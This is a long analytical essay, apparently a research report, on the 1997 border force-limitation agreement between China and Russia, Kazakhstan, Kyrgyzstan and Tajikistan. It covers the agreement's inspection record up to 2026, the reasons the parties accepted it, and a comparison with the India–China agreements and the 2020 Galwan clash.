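A single member of the Joint Party can leave by writing to China and to its three partners. The parties must then apparently hold talks about the ceilings and the forces near the border, which they could hardly avoid because the four states share their ceilings. If Kazakhstan left, the other three would still have a combined allowance of 90 tanks in the western section but a much shorter border, and China would want the figure cut. If Russia left, the Joint Party would have no forces in the eastern section, and China would be limiting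 its troops there without any limits on the other side in return.

### From Primorye to the fiftieth session

Kazakhstan's ratification law dates from 30 June 1998, so the 1997 agreement cannot have taken effect before then. The trial inspection in Primorye in October 1999 covered ground troops, air force and border service facilities, according to the briefing that FAS excerpted.

The group held its 37th session in November 2017. At two sessions a year, the first would have been in the autumn of 1999, when the inspections began, so the group seems to have kept to its timetable for 18 years with hardly a gap.

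The Joint Control Group did not keep to two sessions a year after 2017. At that rate, its 50th session would have fallen in the spring of 2024. But in June 2026 an officer of an inspected Chinese unit told PLA Daily that his unit had prepared for the year's inspections in line with the 50th session. This suggests that the 50th was the latest session and was held in late 2025 or early 2026. If so, the group missed three or four sessions.

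Xinhua's *China completes border disarmament inspections with four countries* (2017) reports that the two sides had carried out more than 140 inspections by November 2017. The quota allowed up to 12 a year between the two sides during the two years of reductions, and eight a year after that. This comes to about 150 from late 1999 to the end of 2017, so both sides used nearly all of their visits. Governments that had lost interest in the agreement would probably have let some lapse. China also has an office in its defence ministry for carrying out the two agreements.

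No later total seems to be public. At eight inspections a year since 2017, the total would be a little over 210 by the end of 2026, or just under 200 if inspections had paused for two years.

The total is spread over two sides, two sections and 27 years. If China had used all its inspections in the eastern section, it would have made about 56 visits there by the end of 2026: six during the reductions and two in each of the next 25 years. That is slightly too few to visit each of the 60 declared Russian sites assumed in the earlier calculation once.

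### The inspections of 2026

In 2026 the parties used their whole quota of eight inspections, in four rounds. Each round included one visit by the Joint Party to China and one by China to the Joint Party.

| Round | Border | Site in China | Site on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May to 4 June | Russian, eastern section | Patrol-boat unit of an army border brigade | Air-defence missile brigade in Birobidzhan |
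| From 9 June | Kazakh | Regiment of the Xinjiang military district | Kazakh border department near Chundzha, planned for 15 June |
| Summer | Kyrgyz | Unknown | Unknown |
| 26 August to early September | Russian, eastern section | Military subdistrict in Jixi | 338th rocket artillery brigade in Primorye |

In the first round, the Joint Party's team entered China at Tongjiang, a crossing on the Amur. Officers of the patrol-boat unit described its location, barracks layout and the personnel present. The inspectors then looked at equipment stores and living quarters. The Chinese team crossed into Russia at Nizhneleninskoye and inspected the brigade in Birobidzhan. The visit to Russia took place on 2–3 June, according to Sputnik, which cited the Russian defence ministry.

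The second round followed within a week. The Joint Party's inspectors entered at Khorgos on the morning of 9 June, and PLA Daily reported that the preparatory meeting took place that afternoon. An officer of the Xinjiang regiment went through its authorised strength, types of equipment and buildings. The inspectors visited several rooms and stores, then returned to the meeting room, where their Kazakh leader signed the report.

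Only one sentence in Sputnik's September account mentions the third round, placing it on the Kyrgyz border. In the last round, the Chinese team went first, inspecting the 338th brigade in late August. The Joint Party's team entered China at Suifenhe on 1 September and visited the subdistrict in Jixi.

The reports describe no visit to the Tajik border or to the short western stretch of the Russian–Chinese border. With two inspections a year in the western section, a side can reach at most two of the four countries there, so the parties probably rotate. Whole stretches of the border must go uninspected for a year or more. All eight visits fell between late May and early September. If 2027 follows the same pattern, neither side will send a team for more than eight months.

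The choice of sites reflects where the two armies station their units. Chinese inspectors saw two combat brigades on the Russian side. In China, the Joint Party's inspectors saw patrol boats and the offices of a subdistrict, a headquarters that mainly handles recruitment, reserves and militia. China keeps its heavier units further back from the border, so the inspectors may have had few sites of greater interest to choose from.

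Every reported finding was favourable. PLA Daily reported that the Joint Party's inspectors gave their Chinese hosts' work full approval. In June, according to Zvezda, the Russian defence ministry said that the Chinese inspectors were satisfied that Russia was meeting its obligations and had confirmed that the monitoring worked. In August, Zvezda reported the same conclusion about the rocket artillery brigade.

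Every team whose size is known had nine members, two more than the protocol allows. Both sides sent teams of this size in both sections, which suggests a standing rule. Most likely, two interpreters accompany seven inspectors, since a team has to work in Russian and Chinese, but the parties may have raised the limit to nine, the figure in the European treaty.

### The pandemic and the war in Ukraine

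Inspections very probably stopped for a time during the pandemic, though neither government seems to have announced it. China restricted entry and quarantined most arrivals from early 2020 until January 2023. A team facing two weeks in quarantine could not usefully have made a 24-hour visit on ten days' notice. The protocol lets a host delay an inspection of a declared site for force majeure, and an epidemic would qualify. The missing sessions of the Joint Control Group are consistent with a pause in inspections, though the group could have skipped sessions while some inspections went ahead.

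As of 2026, the war in Ukraine had not stopped the visits. Russia barred American inspectors from its nuclear bases in August 2022 and left the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in November 2023. But it still lets Chinese officers into its barracks in the Far East, where they can see how many soldiers and launchers are present and infer how many are at the front.

The visit to the 338th brigade that August may therefore have taught China more about the state of the Russian army than the announcements suggest. Russia has used rocket artillery heavily in Ukraine, and a brigade of this kind could easily have sent some of its launchers there. The finding that its weapons met the requirements would not rule this out, because a ceiling is a maximum and missing launchers cannot breach it. The Russian officers could have explained at the briefing why there were fewer launchers in the vehicle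 sheds than in the tables. The agreement's secrecy rules would prevent China from telling anyone what it learned.

The war has also made compliance easier. Russia has moved troops away from the border zone, and because it is short of soldiers at the front, it has little reason to hide extra ones near Khabarovsk. The inspections are now politically easy for both sides, too. Shi noted that the June visit came as Vladimir Putin was calling China and Russia "natural allies". The visiting Chinese officers laid flowers at war memorials, and in August the Russian hosts put on a concert for them.

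### How far to trust the record

Almost everything the public knows about these inspections comes from the inspected governments. For example, when the Tajik news agency Avesta reported the September inspection in China, it attributed its account to the Chinese defence ministry, although Tajikistan was one of the four participating states.

The reports still leave little doubt that the inspections take place. They give crossing points, dates, units and the names of officers, and the Russian and Chinese accounts of the same visit agree on the type of unit and the region. If the two defence ministries were inventing all of this together, they would gain little from it, and with four rounds a year somebody would eventually make a mistake.

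The parties could have published the same favourable findings after a violation and dealt with the problem in the Joint Control Group, so a quarter of a century without an announced problem is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems. Clerks make errors in any system that counts thousands of vehicles, so there must have been at least some discrepancies that nobody announced.

Another weakness of the statements about force levels is that they may not cover the limits that matter most. Xinhua reported in 2017 that troops and weapons were below the ceilings, and the Russian embassy in Kyrgyzstan said the same in 2025. This is quite likely to be true, because the ceilings are so high.

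The five governments also signed a memorandum on the same day as the 1997 agreement. It is confidential under its own terms, but Kazakhstan appears to have published it along with the ratification law. The zakonpravo.kz translation of this part is very poor. The memorandum's starting point seems to be that some forces would be well below the ceilings even after the reductions. China apparently promised not to increase its forces in the eastern section once the agreement took effect, and the Joint Party seems to have made the same promise for the western section. A side could still go up to its ceiling in exceptional circumstances that threatened security and stability. It would then have to tell the other side how many troops and weapons it was adding, and the two could agree on extra inspections.

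This would explain the "understanding" about additional deployments in Yeltsin's letters of February 1997. It also changes what a report of compliance needs to cover. China listed no tanks in the zone in 1997. If it had since brought in 1,000, it would still be far below its ceiling of 3,810, and both governments could truthfully say that forces were under the limits. But unless China could point to exceptional circumstances, it would have broken the promise that probably reassured Russia most. No public statement about the inspections mentions the memorandum, so outsiders cannot tell whether the parties still observe it. A later clause in the memorandum may also loosen the promise, but the translation is too damaged to show by how much.

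A record of the group handling a serious dispute would be more convincing than many more favourable reports. The public record contains no extraordinary session and no inspection on request. The parties may never have needed either, may have used both without disclosing it, or may have avoided them because a formal accusation would have embarrassed a partner. The European treaty left a better record of how disputes were handled, because its parties argued publicly about the Soviet divisions transferred to the navy and outsiders could follow how they settled the matter.

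It is even harder to show that the agreements kept the peace. The last serious fighting on the Russian–Chinese border was in 1969, 30 years before the first inspection. By 1999 both armies had cut their forces, the governments had settled most of the border, and Russia was selling China fighter aircraft. Any of these could explain the calm since then, and the inspections probably depended on good relations more than they contributed to them. Russia's treatment of European and American inspectors after 2022 also suggests that inspections depend on good relations.

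The agreements could still have helped slightly. A Russian commander in Khabarovsk who receives a list of Chinese units every December, and sends officers to check a few of them, has less reason to plan for the worst when he hears a rumour about troops across the river. Testing whether this matters in practice would require a case in which one side had real cause for alarm and the agreements either reassured it or failed to. The closest publicly known case is the surprise drill of July 2013, but neither government has published what it asked or told the other that weekend.

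## Why China accepted inspection

In the 1990s Chinese officials generally saw openness about their armed forces as a risk. Yet from 1999 they regularly let Russian and Central Asian officers into barracks in the border zone. No Chinese record of that decision is public, so every explanation for it relies on official statements, the order of events or the terms of the agreements.

Most explanations address why China wanted good relations with its northern and western neighbours. That leaves open why it accepted inspectors, since good relations did not require them. The 1996 agreement provided for none, and China could have stopped there. A full explanation also has to show what made inspection tolerable, and perhaps even useful, to an army that disliked outside scrutiny. Anyone who hopes to repeat the result needs to distinguish China's motive for good relations from what made inspection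 acceptable, because negotiators can copy a treaty's terms but can't give a government a motive it lacks.

The Chinese government's first defence white paper, published in July 1998, fifteen months after the second signing, says little about inspection. Its chapter on foreign relations, *IV. International Security Cooperation*, summarises the 1996 agreement's rules on exercises, notices and observers. It mentions the reduction of forces only in passing and does not mention the inspections. The 1997 agreement may not have been in force yet, which could explain the omission, but Beijing was still publicising the trust between the five states and not their inspections of each other.

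### A quiet border while China modernised

Kenneth Allen, who studied China's confidence-building measures for the Stimson Center, an American research institute, concluded that China used them mainly to keep its neighbourhood calm so that its economy could grow. His essay appeared in *Investigating Confidence-Building Measures in the Asia–Pacific Region*, edited by Singh (1999). Official Chinese papers of the time support his conclusion. In November 1995, as the border talks were speeding up, China's State Council (1995) published a white paper on arms control that put economic development first and made defence subordinate to it. The foreword of *China's National Defense in 1998* (State Council, 1998) singled out the need for "a favorable peripheral environment", meaning calm neighbours. *China's National Defense in 2000* (Chinese government, 2000) repeated the point in almost the same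 words.

Governments write white papers partly to reassure foreigners, and Allen notes that the one from 1995 was an attempt to calm fears of a "China threat". But the budget figures in it point the same way. They show defence falling from 5.6 percent of the economy in 1979 to 1.3 percent in 1994, with military spending rising more slowly than prices. The army shrank from 4.24 million people to 3.2 million by 1990. (Foreign estimates of the 1997 defence budget ran from four to ten times the official figure, so the levels are doubtful even if the trend is right.)

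Chinese strategy had changed too. In 1985 the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, told the military to stop preparing for an early, major nuclear war and prepare instead for limited wars around China's borders, including at sea. The major war would presumably have been with the Soviet Union, so a large army in the north was now much less useful.

By 1990, according to State Council figures, China had finished cutting its army by more than a million troops. That was the year of the guiding principles and long before any ceiling applied, so the dates do not fit Allen's argument that the border measures helped China make the cut. Allen also argues that the measures let China withdraw some of its forces. This is doubtful near Russia, because China's list of weapons in the zone in 1997 appears to contain no tanks that it could have withdrawn.

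The agreements probably also made it safer for China to leave the north thinly defended. A Russian build-up near the border would have broken an agreed limit on forces, and Chinese inspectors might have noticed it. That would have helped the Chinese army as it turned its attention to the coast and Taiwan.

The agreements may be more closely linked to Taiwan. China held large exercises opposite the island and fired missiles into the sea near it in 1995 and 1996, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. About a month after the crisis peaked, the five presidents signed the first agreement in Shanghai. The crisis cannot have caused that agreement, because the negotiators had hoped to finish it by 1994. It may have made China more eager to finish the second one, which was stalled in spring 1996 and settled by the end of the year, but this is a guess from the timing.

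Good relations with Moscow also gave China access to weapons. The United States suspended military cooperation with China after the killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989. The next year General Liu Huaqing, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, went to Moscow, and the two governments began to discuss arms sales worth billions of dollars. Allen counts this access among the benefits of confidence-building with Russia. But China bought its licence to build Su-27 fighters before the five states agreed on any inspections. Although the arms trade gave China a reason to be friendly to Russia, it does little to explain why China let Russian officers into its barracks.

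### Insecurity at home

The most developed theory of China's behaviour on its borders is about territorial disputes. Fravel (2005), in *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation*, asked why China had settled 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, usually accepting less than half of the contested land. He argues that Chinese leaders compromised on territory when their regime was insecure at home.

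A government with a territorial dispute can threaten force, offer a compromise or simply keep its claim alive. Keeping the claim alive is usually safest, because war is dangerous and giving up land is unpopular. But an open claim spoils relations with the neighbour, which matters much more when leaders face a revolt or a crisis of legitimacy and need the neighbour's help. They may want it to stop sheltering rebels, to trade more, or to treat them as the country's rightful government, so they give up some of the claim in exchange.

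Fravel tests this by comparing the dates of China's offers with those of its internal crises, and supports the comparison with party documents and memoirs. For example, China offered compromises to Burma, Nepal and India within about a year after the Tibetan revolt of 1959. Two of his later cases overlap with the military talks.

One explanation is the crisis of 1989. The crackdown in Beijing brought Western sanctions, and communist governments were collapsing across Eastern Europe. Before June 1989, China had insisted on settling the eastern and western sections of the Soviet border together. Afterwards it agreed to settle them separately, and the talks sped up. Qian Qichen, the foreign minister, said in 1990 that "diplomacy is the extension of internal affairs."

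The other case is Xinjiang, where demonstrations, bombings and armed clashes grew more frequent in the 1990s. Uighurs, the region's largest Muslim people, also lived across the border in Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and some had organised in support of an independent state. In a leaked 1996 document, the party's Central Committee told officials to use diplomacy to get the neighbouring governments to "limit and weaken" separatist activity on their soil. China settled for far less than the more than 34,000 square kilometres it claimed in Central Asia, although the new states were in no position to resist pressure.

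| Neighbour | Agreements | China's share of the disputed land, from Fravel's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, eastern section | 1991 | About 52% |
| Kazakhstan | 1994 to 1997 | About 22% |
| Kyrgyzstan | 1996 and 1999 | About 32% |
| Tajikistan, Pamir mountains | 2002 | About 4% |

China got help against separatism in return. Kazakhstan sent suspected separatists back to China, closed newspapers and dissolved political parties. Wacker describes arrests, extraditions and temporary bans on Uighur organisations in several neighbouring republics. The Jamestown Foundation reported that the presidents of Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan each met Jiang Zemin on the day of the 1997 signing and condemned "ethnic separatism".

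Fravel writes about disputes over land and mentions the demilitarisation talks only in passing, as one of the ways China built up what became the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. Using his argument to explain why China accepted inspection is therefore a further inference, and it is stronger for the western section of the border than for the eastern.

In the east, the crisis of 1989 came too late to explain why China wanted the forces cut. China had been demanding Soviet troop cuts since 1982 and had agreed on the aim with Gorbachev weeks before the crackdown. The crisis may have sped up the talks that followed. But the theory predicts that China would make the concessions, and Russia made several of the larger ones in the military talks, including those on the zone and the data exchange. China made concessions too, most clearly on its proposal for a pullback. Admitting inspectors could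 be another, though China gained the right to send its own in return.

In the west, China's worry about revolt in Xinjiang explains well why it wanted all three Central Asian governments to sign, but not why anyone would inspect them. Wacker thinks Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan probably had to do nothing to comply, since they were still forming their armies, and Russian troops patrolled the Kyrgyz border with China until 1999. If anything, worry about revolt gave China a reason to keep foreign officers away from its garrisons in Xinjiang. That worry also has no bearing on the Amur and the Ussuri, where the agreement permits nearly all the weapons.

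### An alternative to alliances

Chinese leaders had long objected to military alliances, whoever they were aimed at. In a speech to the Russian parliament on 23 April 1997, Jiang said that China would not join any military bloc, according to *China and the U.S.–Japan*, a paper on Chinese views of the American alliances in Asia. That day he and Yeltsin issued a joint declaration, which the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV has reproduced as *Sino-Russian Joint Statement in 1997* (1997). They presented the two border agreements as a possible "new model" of regional security after the Cold War, and in the same paragraph expressed concern about attempts to enlarge military blocs. They signed the 1997 agreement the next day.

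Wen Wei Po, a Hong Kong newspaper close to Beijing, had been blunter a year earlier. Wacker recounts that it contrasted the Shanghai agreement, which reduced military activity, with NATO and the US-Japan alliance, which were expanding. Chinese commentators also cited the agreement as proof that talk of a Chinese threat was baseless.

By July 1998 this had become official doctrine. The white paper's chapter on security cooperation presents the border agreements as examples of a "new kind of security concept", under which states would seek equal security through dialogue, stay out of each other's internal affairs and avoid targeting any third party. That November, the US Department of Defense in effect replied that American alliances had created the stability in which China's economy was growing. Allen treats this as the two governments' main disagreement over what kept Asia peaceful.

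More official documents support this explanation than any other, but they show how China presented the agreements once it had them, or nearly had them. The talks began in 1989, when the Warsaw Pact still existed and NATO had no plans to expand into Eastern Europe, so they cannot have started because China wanted to offer an alternative to NATO enlargement.

Fravel also rejects the idea that China compromised on its borders to balance American power. He notes that Chinese defence spending and training did not keep pace with the shift in power after 1991, and that China had compromised with Moscow before the Soviet collapse. This argument, too, is about territory rather than the military agreements. In the military talks, the wish for a showpiece probably mattered at the end, by giving the presidents a reason to settle what their defence ministries had not. Yeltsin said much the same about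 the Russian side.

Much less is known about the Chinese army's view. The army did not always agree with the diplomats. Fravel notes that during talks on the border with Vietnam, it reportedly withdrew its members from a joint working group in protest at Chinese concessions. There are no similar reports about the inspections. Chinese officers may have objected in private, or they may have found the terms easy to accept.

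### What made inspectors acceptable

In its 1995 white paper, China's State Council set out general conditions for arms control. It said that all states, big or small, should take part as equals, and that agreements must not impair any state's sovereignty. States should reach agreements voluntarily, in light of conditions in their region. The State Council also accused the major powers of practising discriminatory arms control at the expense of developing countries.

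On paper, the 1997 agreement met these conditions. It gave both sides the same ceilings, the same number of visits and the same rules for conducting them. Equal terms were especially important on the Russian border, much of which goes back to treaties that China regards as unequal because the Russian empire obtained them when China was weak. If Russian officers had gained the right to inspect Chinese barracks without Chinese officers gaining the same right in return, the agreement would have looked like another of these treaties. No published Chinese statement from the talks makes this comparison, but the negotiators are unlikely to have missed it.

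The same attitude appears in Chinese military writing published much later. *A Review of U.S.-USSR Confidence-Building Measures During the Cold War*, by Ge, an officer and researcher in the Chinese army, recommends that China pursue such measures with the United States through private channels and with roughly equivalent concessions. The article is evidence of a lasting preference, though it cannot show what the negotiators of the 1990s were thinking.

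China accepted some inequality. It let Russia close Khabarovsk and Vladivostok to inspectors without asking to close any Chinese cities. It seems to have cared most that no duty should fall on China alone.

Reciprocity also gave China the right to watch surplus tanks being cut up. China had reason to want this, since its demands in 1990 about equipment and barracks suggest that it feared the Soviet army might come back. In return, China had to show very little, because its heavy units were outside the zone.

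This argument is an inference from the 1990 Soviet chart and the lists attached to the treaty. Unlike the broader motives, it suggests why China might have actively wanted inspections, since equal rules required China to give up less than Russia and allowed it to learn more.

Even so, the inspections went against what Chinese officials and scholars usually said about openness. They told Allen's generation of American researchers that openness would expose China's weakness and that uncertainty about Chinese forces was itself a deterrent. They thought the United States could be open because openness advertised its strength. Zhu Mingzhuan and Bo Yan developed this argument further for a workshop described in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chinese Perspectives on Transparency and Security* (2003). They argued that states should be clear about their intentions, but that weaker states need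 to stay vague about what their forces can do.

Sha Zukang, the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said in a speech at the United Nations in November 1997, seven months after the Moscow signing, that no single standard of military openness could suit every country. He said workable measures were possible only within specific treaties that the parties had negotiated to fit their own needs. Allen's summary of the speech does not mention the border agreements, but the agreements fit Sha's description closely. They cover a narrow strip along the border, list the types of weapon to be counted and keep the results confidential to the parties.

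They also exposed few secrets that China could have kept. Russia had satellites, and the Chinese units involved were within 100 kilometres of its territory. Liu Gongliang, a physicist who advised China's negotiators on the nuclear test ban, later argued, according to a summary by the Union of Concerned Scientists, that governments agree to disclose information once the benefits outweigh the burden of protecting "increasingly fragile secrets". Liu was talking about nuclear tests, but his argument also applies to barracks that a neighbour can photograph from space.

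China did not accept inspection of its nuclear forces. Allen classes the nuclear pledges that China and Russia exchanged in 1994 as declaratory, meaning that they rest on each government's word. Because China accepted inspectors for conventional units near the border in the same decade and with the same partner, friendship with Russia cannot be the whole explanation. The State Council held that the states with the largest arsenals had a special responsibility to disarm. Equal inspection of very unequal arsenals would also have offered China little, and Russia had no evident wish to open its missile bases to Chinese officers.

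Reciprocity was probably the term China needed most. If it had wanted the agreement badly enough, China might have accepted a somewhat wider zone, or even the publication of a few totals. It is much less likely that it would have admitted Russian inspectors without the right to send its own.

### Why Russia and Central Asia agreed

Russia's reasons overlapped with China's. Wacker stresses that decades of hostility had been expensive for both countries, and the Russian government of the 1990s could hardly pay the army it had. It was already cutting that army, so it gave up little in exchange for a legal limit on Chinese troops. Russia also wanted a partner against NATO enlargement and a customer for its arms factories. Inspection posed little difficulty because Russian officers were already used to it from Europe.

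The Central Asian governments gave up even less. Besides the protection of a joint delegation, they wanted China to recognise their borders. China made this easier for Tajikistan by not pressing its territorial claim during the first years of the civil war, because it did not want to weaken President Rahmonov. Wacker thinks the Uighur groups never had much hope of official support, because the region's rulers valued stability and existing borders as much as China's leaders did.

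The land settlements that came with the military agreements did cause political trouble. In 2001 opposition members of the Kyrgyz parliament accused President Akayev of violating the constitution by giving 90,000 hectares to China. The military agreements seem to have caused little trouble of this kind, apart from the Uighur protests of 1996. Kyrgyzstan had no tanks for the agreements to limit, so few voters in Bishkek would have noticed the limit.

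### What "regional" meant

Chinese officials called the agreements a contribution to regional security, but the parties were only the states that had inherited the problem of the old border between China and the Soviet Union. Mongolia is not a party, although it borders both Russia and China, lies between the eastern and western sections of the old border, and had hosted a large part of the Soviet force that China wanted gone. Uzbekistan, which has no border with China, is not a party either.

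The parties also excluded outsiders. They negotiated in private, without a mediator or the United States. Unlike the members of the European treaty, China never had to decide whether to let American inspectors into its barracks or let an international agency judge its conduct.

The regional format also settled practical questions that are much harder for distant powers. The parties could draw the zone along their shared border. Each side could see why the other worried about tanks there, and a side that refused inspectors could expect its neighbour to do the same. A quarrel would also have disrupted trade, the marking of the border and cooperation against separatists, which all mattered more to these governments than a few hundred tanks.

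The agreements were regional but not multilateral in the usual sense, because China faced the other states as one joint delegation. China's 1998 white paper recommends that states adopt confidence-building measures in border areas "on a bilateral basis". Allen found that China preferred bilateral arrangements across its security policy, although it was beginning to take part in larger forums. A Chinese text published by China Daily (2005) credits the two military agreements with laying the foundation for the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which had more members and a much broader agenda. But the organisation has not extended the inspections to its newer members.

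The five presidents suggested in 1996 that their cooperation could serve as a model for the rest of Asia. Wacker observed five years later that China praised such proposals in public but was passive or even opposed when others tried to apply the approach to Northeast Asia. Any arrangement there would probably have involved Japan, South Korea and the American forces based in both. Wacker concluded that China would accept binding multilateral institutions only if it lost no sovereignty or the benefits clearly outweighed the loss. On the old Soviet border, China kept the loss small by choosing who took part and what they could see.

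## The India–China agreement and other cases that test the explanations

Seven months after the Shanghai signing, China signed a similar agreement with India. The two armies carried out parts of it for years, but they never exchanged data on their forces or inspected each other. In June 2020, their soldiers fought a deadly battle in Ladakh. Like Russia, India borders China and negotiated with it without outsiders, so comparing the two cases helps show which other conditions mattered.

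China's motives were similar too. Gokhale (2023), in *Stabilizing the Border*, writes that China wanted a quiet south-western frontier after the unrest in Tibet in 1988–89, and that the Communist Party feared becoming the next target of Western subversion. Two of the motives suggested for the northern border, calm neighbours and insecurity at home, were therefore present on the southern one. They produced a signature but no inspectors. (Gokhale is a former Indian foreign secretary, so his account of who caused the later failure may favour India.)

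### Two agreements from the same year

India and China fought a war over their border in 1962 and still disagree about where it runs. A Line of Actual Control about 3,500 kilometres long separates the land that each army holds, but the governments have never agreed on its course either. In September 1993 they promised to respect the line, to keep their forces near it to a "minimum level" and to reduce them to ceilings they would negotiate later. The agreement of 29 November 1996 added detail. *Fact-Sheet on Agreements Signed* (1997), printed in the Journal of Peace Studies, summarises it article by article.

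| Subject | Shanghai, April 1996 | India–China, November 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceilings on forces | None, left to the 1997 agreement | Promised, with zones and numbers to follow |
| Largest exercise | 40,000 troops in the east, 4,000 in the west | About 15,000 troops close to the line |
| Mandatory notice of an exercise | More than 25,000 troops | More than about 5,000 troops |
| Data on forces | Every December | Only as part of the talks on ceilings |
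| Observers at exercises | Mandatory from 35,000 troops | None |
| Doubts about compliance | Reply within seven days, visit if the host offers one | Right to ask, no deadline, no visit |
| Combat aircraft | No limit on flights | None within 10 km of the line without notice |
| Firing near the line | One regiment at a time within 15 km | None within 2 km, with some exceptions |

The Indian agreement is stricter about exercises. Either side must give notice before training 6,000 soldiers near the Himalayan line, while Russia can train 25,000 beside the Amur without notice. The lower thresholds suit mountains where few roads can supply a large force. But the rule on the largest exercises applies only "in close proximity" to the line. The agreement gives no distance, and nobody could have measured one because the two sides had not agreed where the line was.

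The list of weapons due for ceilings is also longer than the one China later agreed with Russia and Central Asia. It includes surface-to-air missiles, 120-millimetre mortars and guns of 75 millimetres or more, whereas the 1997 agreement counts only artillery of 122 millimetres or more. India and China never agreed on the numbers, although in December 1996 their agreement could reasonably have seemed to go further on force limits than the Shanghai text, which had none. The five northern states agreed on their numbers within five months.

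The 1993 agreement also left verification for later, with the two sides promising to work out its form, method and scale through consultations. *Cooperative Monitoring for Confidence Building*, a study from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, used the 1993 and 1996 agreements to develop models for monitoring the border. India and China do not seem to have adopted any of them.

### What the two armies carried out

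The rules for meetings between patrols worked best. Officers met at designated points along the line, and a 2005 protocol set out what soldiers should do when they came face to face. Gokhale credits these procedures with preventing any major stand-off between 1993 and 2013. The ban on firing near the line also held for a long time, and at Galwan in 2020 the soldiers fought with clubs and stones.

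The two sides acknowledged the main obstacle to the rest in Article X of the agreement. Some provisions could not take full effect until they had a common understanding of the line, and they were to exchange maps of all of it. In June 1999 they agreed how to do this. Their experts exchanged maps of the middle sector first, then turned to the western sector in Ladakh but never finished there, possibly because the two maps differed too much. The work stopped in the spring of 2003 and has not resumed in that form.

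The talks on ceilings had already faded. Experts discussed them in 1994 and 1995 but could not agree on a definition of "mutual and equal security", the principle meant to govern the reductions. Gokhale finds no serious discussion of force reductions after 1998. India tested nuclear weapons that May and named China as one reason, which probably made agreement harder. Gokhale also partly blames India's priorities, since it concentrated on managing patrols and clarifying the line. Meanwhile, both armies kept building roads and adding troops, with China building faster.

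### How the missing line blocked the rest

Suppose that in one valley the Indian and Chinese versions of the line are 10 kilometres apart, and that China keeps a battalion with 30 tanks in the gap (all invented figures). On the Chinese map, the tanks are on China's side and count towards its ceiling, but on the Indian map they are on India's side and should not be there. If India accepted a Chinese table that listed the battalion at those coordinates, it could appear to accept the battalion's right to be there. To count the tanks, Indian inspectors would have to pass a Chinese checkpoint on land that India claims.

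The northern negotiators worked around a milder form of this problem in the Pamirs, so an unsettled border does not rule out ceilings or inspection. India and China might have started with the middle sector, where each at least knew what the other claimed.

The difference is probably scale. The Pamirs were a remote part of the area covered by an agreement that was mainly about the Amur and the Ussuri, where Russia and China had already settled nearly all of the border. In the Himalayas, the disputed places are where the Indian and Chinese armies meet and their patrol routes cross, so an agreement that left those places out would have had little worth limiting.

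Even an agreed line might not have been enough, because India rejected equal ceilings. The Chinese side of the line is mostly a high, flat plateau where roads are fairly easy to build. The Indian side has steep, unstable slopes, and its ridges run in a direction that makes it hard to move troops between valleys. Chinese soldiers who withdrew 100 kilometres would still be on the plateau, used to the altitude and able to drive back, whereas Indian soldiers who withdrew might have to acclimatise again and then climb. According to Gokhale, India told China that there could be no parity on such ground, and the two sides agreed that future ceilings should take account of terrain, roads and the time needed to bring troops in.

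India's request was reasonable but difficult to turn into numerical limits. China would have had to accept a lower ceiling or a deeper zone than India. Gokhale doubts that even a much deeper Chinese zone would have compensated for the plateau. Equal rules helped make inspection acceptable to China in the north, but they would have put India at a disadvantage on its border with China.

Gokhale contrasts this with the Russian border, where he thinks similar terrain let both armies move back without either gaining an advantage. That oversimplifies, because the zone restricted Russia far more than China. Russia could accept it mainly because the ceilings were so high. India and China could have tried the same solution, with ceilings set at about the level of the forces already there. This would have required few reductions, but each side could have checked the other's forces against an agreed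 number.

Gokhale's main conclusion is that political trust has to come before force reductions, as it did between China and Russia in the 1990s. The order of events supports him, but trust is hard to observe separately from the agreements it is supposed to explain. If a government signs a treaty and keeps it, it will look in hindsight as if it had trusted its neighbour. The border settlements are firmer evidence because they can be dated. China and Russia had signed both of theirs by 1994, three years before they agreed on ceilings.

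### Galwan and the disengagement

Gokhale dates a change in China's behaviour to about 2007–08, when it began calling the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh "South Tibet" and its patrols went further forward. He suggests that the growing gap in wealth and military capacity between China and India was one cause, and argues that the agreements had worked as long as the two sides were roughly equal. The northern border is evidence that the gap does not explain the change by itself, because China has also outgrown Russia since 1997 yet still sends and receives inspectors. A widening gap is probably more dangerous when the stronger side claims land from the weaker one.

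On 15 June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan valley. India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament that September that twenty Indian soldiers had died (*Text of Raksha Mantri Shri Rajnath Singh Statement in Rajya Sabha*, 2020). China later acknowledged that four of its soldiers had died. Scroll.in reported that Singh, in the same statement, accused China of breaking the 1993 and 1996 agreements by massing troops near the line.

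He may well have been right about the spirit of the agreements, but neither sets a troop limit that China could have exceeded. China could always reply that it had only the minimum number of troops the situation required. The northern ceilings leave much less room for that reply. Troop numbers are also much higher on the Indian border. By the end of 2023, more than 50,000 troops remained on either side of the line in its western sector alone, while the 1997 agreement allows each side 11,000, apart from border troops, along roughly 3,000 kilometres.

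Inspections like those in the north would probably not have prevented the clash. It began when soldiers confronted each other over disputed ground, which a team visiting a barracks on ten days' notice could not have influenced. Ceilings and annual tables might have helped earlier by making that spring's build-up an obvious breach. But without ceilings there was little to verify, so the lack of verification was as much a result of the failed talks as a cause of later trouble. Galwan is therefore better evidence that an agreed line matters than that inspectors do.

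The two sides also disengaged without inspectors. Military commanders met some twenty times in the first three and a half years and separated their troops at one place after another. In October 2024 the two governments agreed on patrolling arrangements, which led to disengagement at all the friction points of 2020, according to the *India-China Bilateral Brief* (2026) from India's Ministry of External Affairs. Disengagement means moving troops apart at particular places, but they can stay in the region. That December India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told parliament that de-escalation would be the next step, India Writes reported.

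Some de-escalation seems to have followed. *India says China has scaled back troop numbers along their border* (Pasricha, 2026) reports that India's defence ministry saw a significant reduction in Chinese deployments during 2025. The ministry apparently counted ten brigade-sized forces near the line and ten more in training areas. There is no Chinese table to compare with this Indian estimate, and the ministry gave no figures for India's own troops. Both countries are still building roads and other infrastructure that would let them send troops back quickly.

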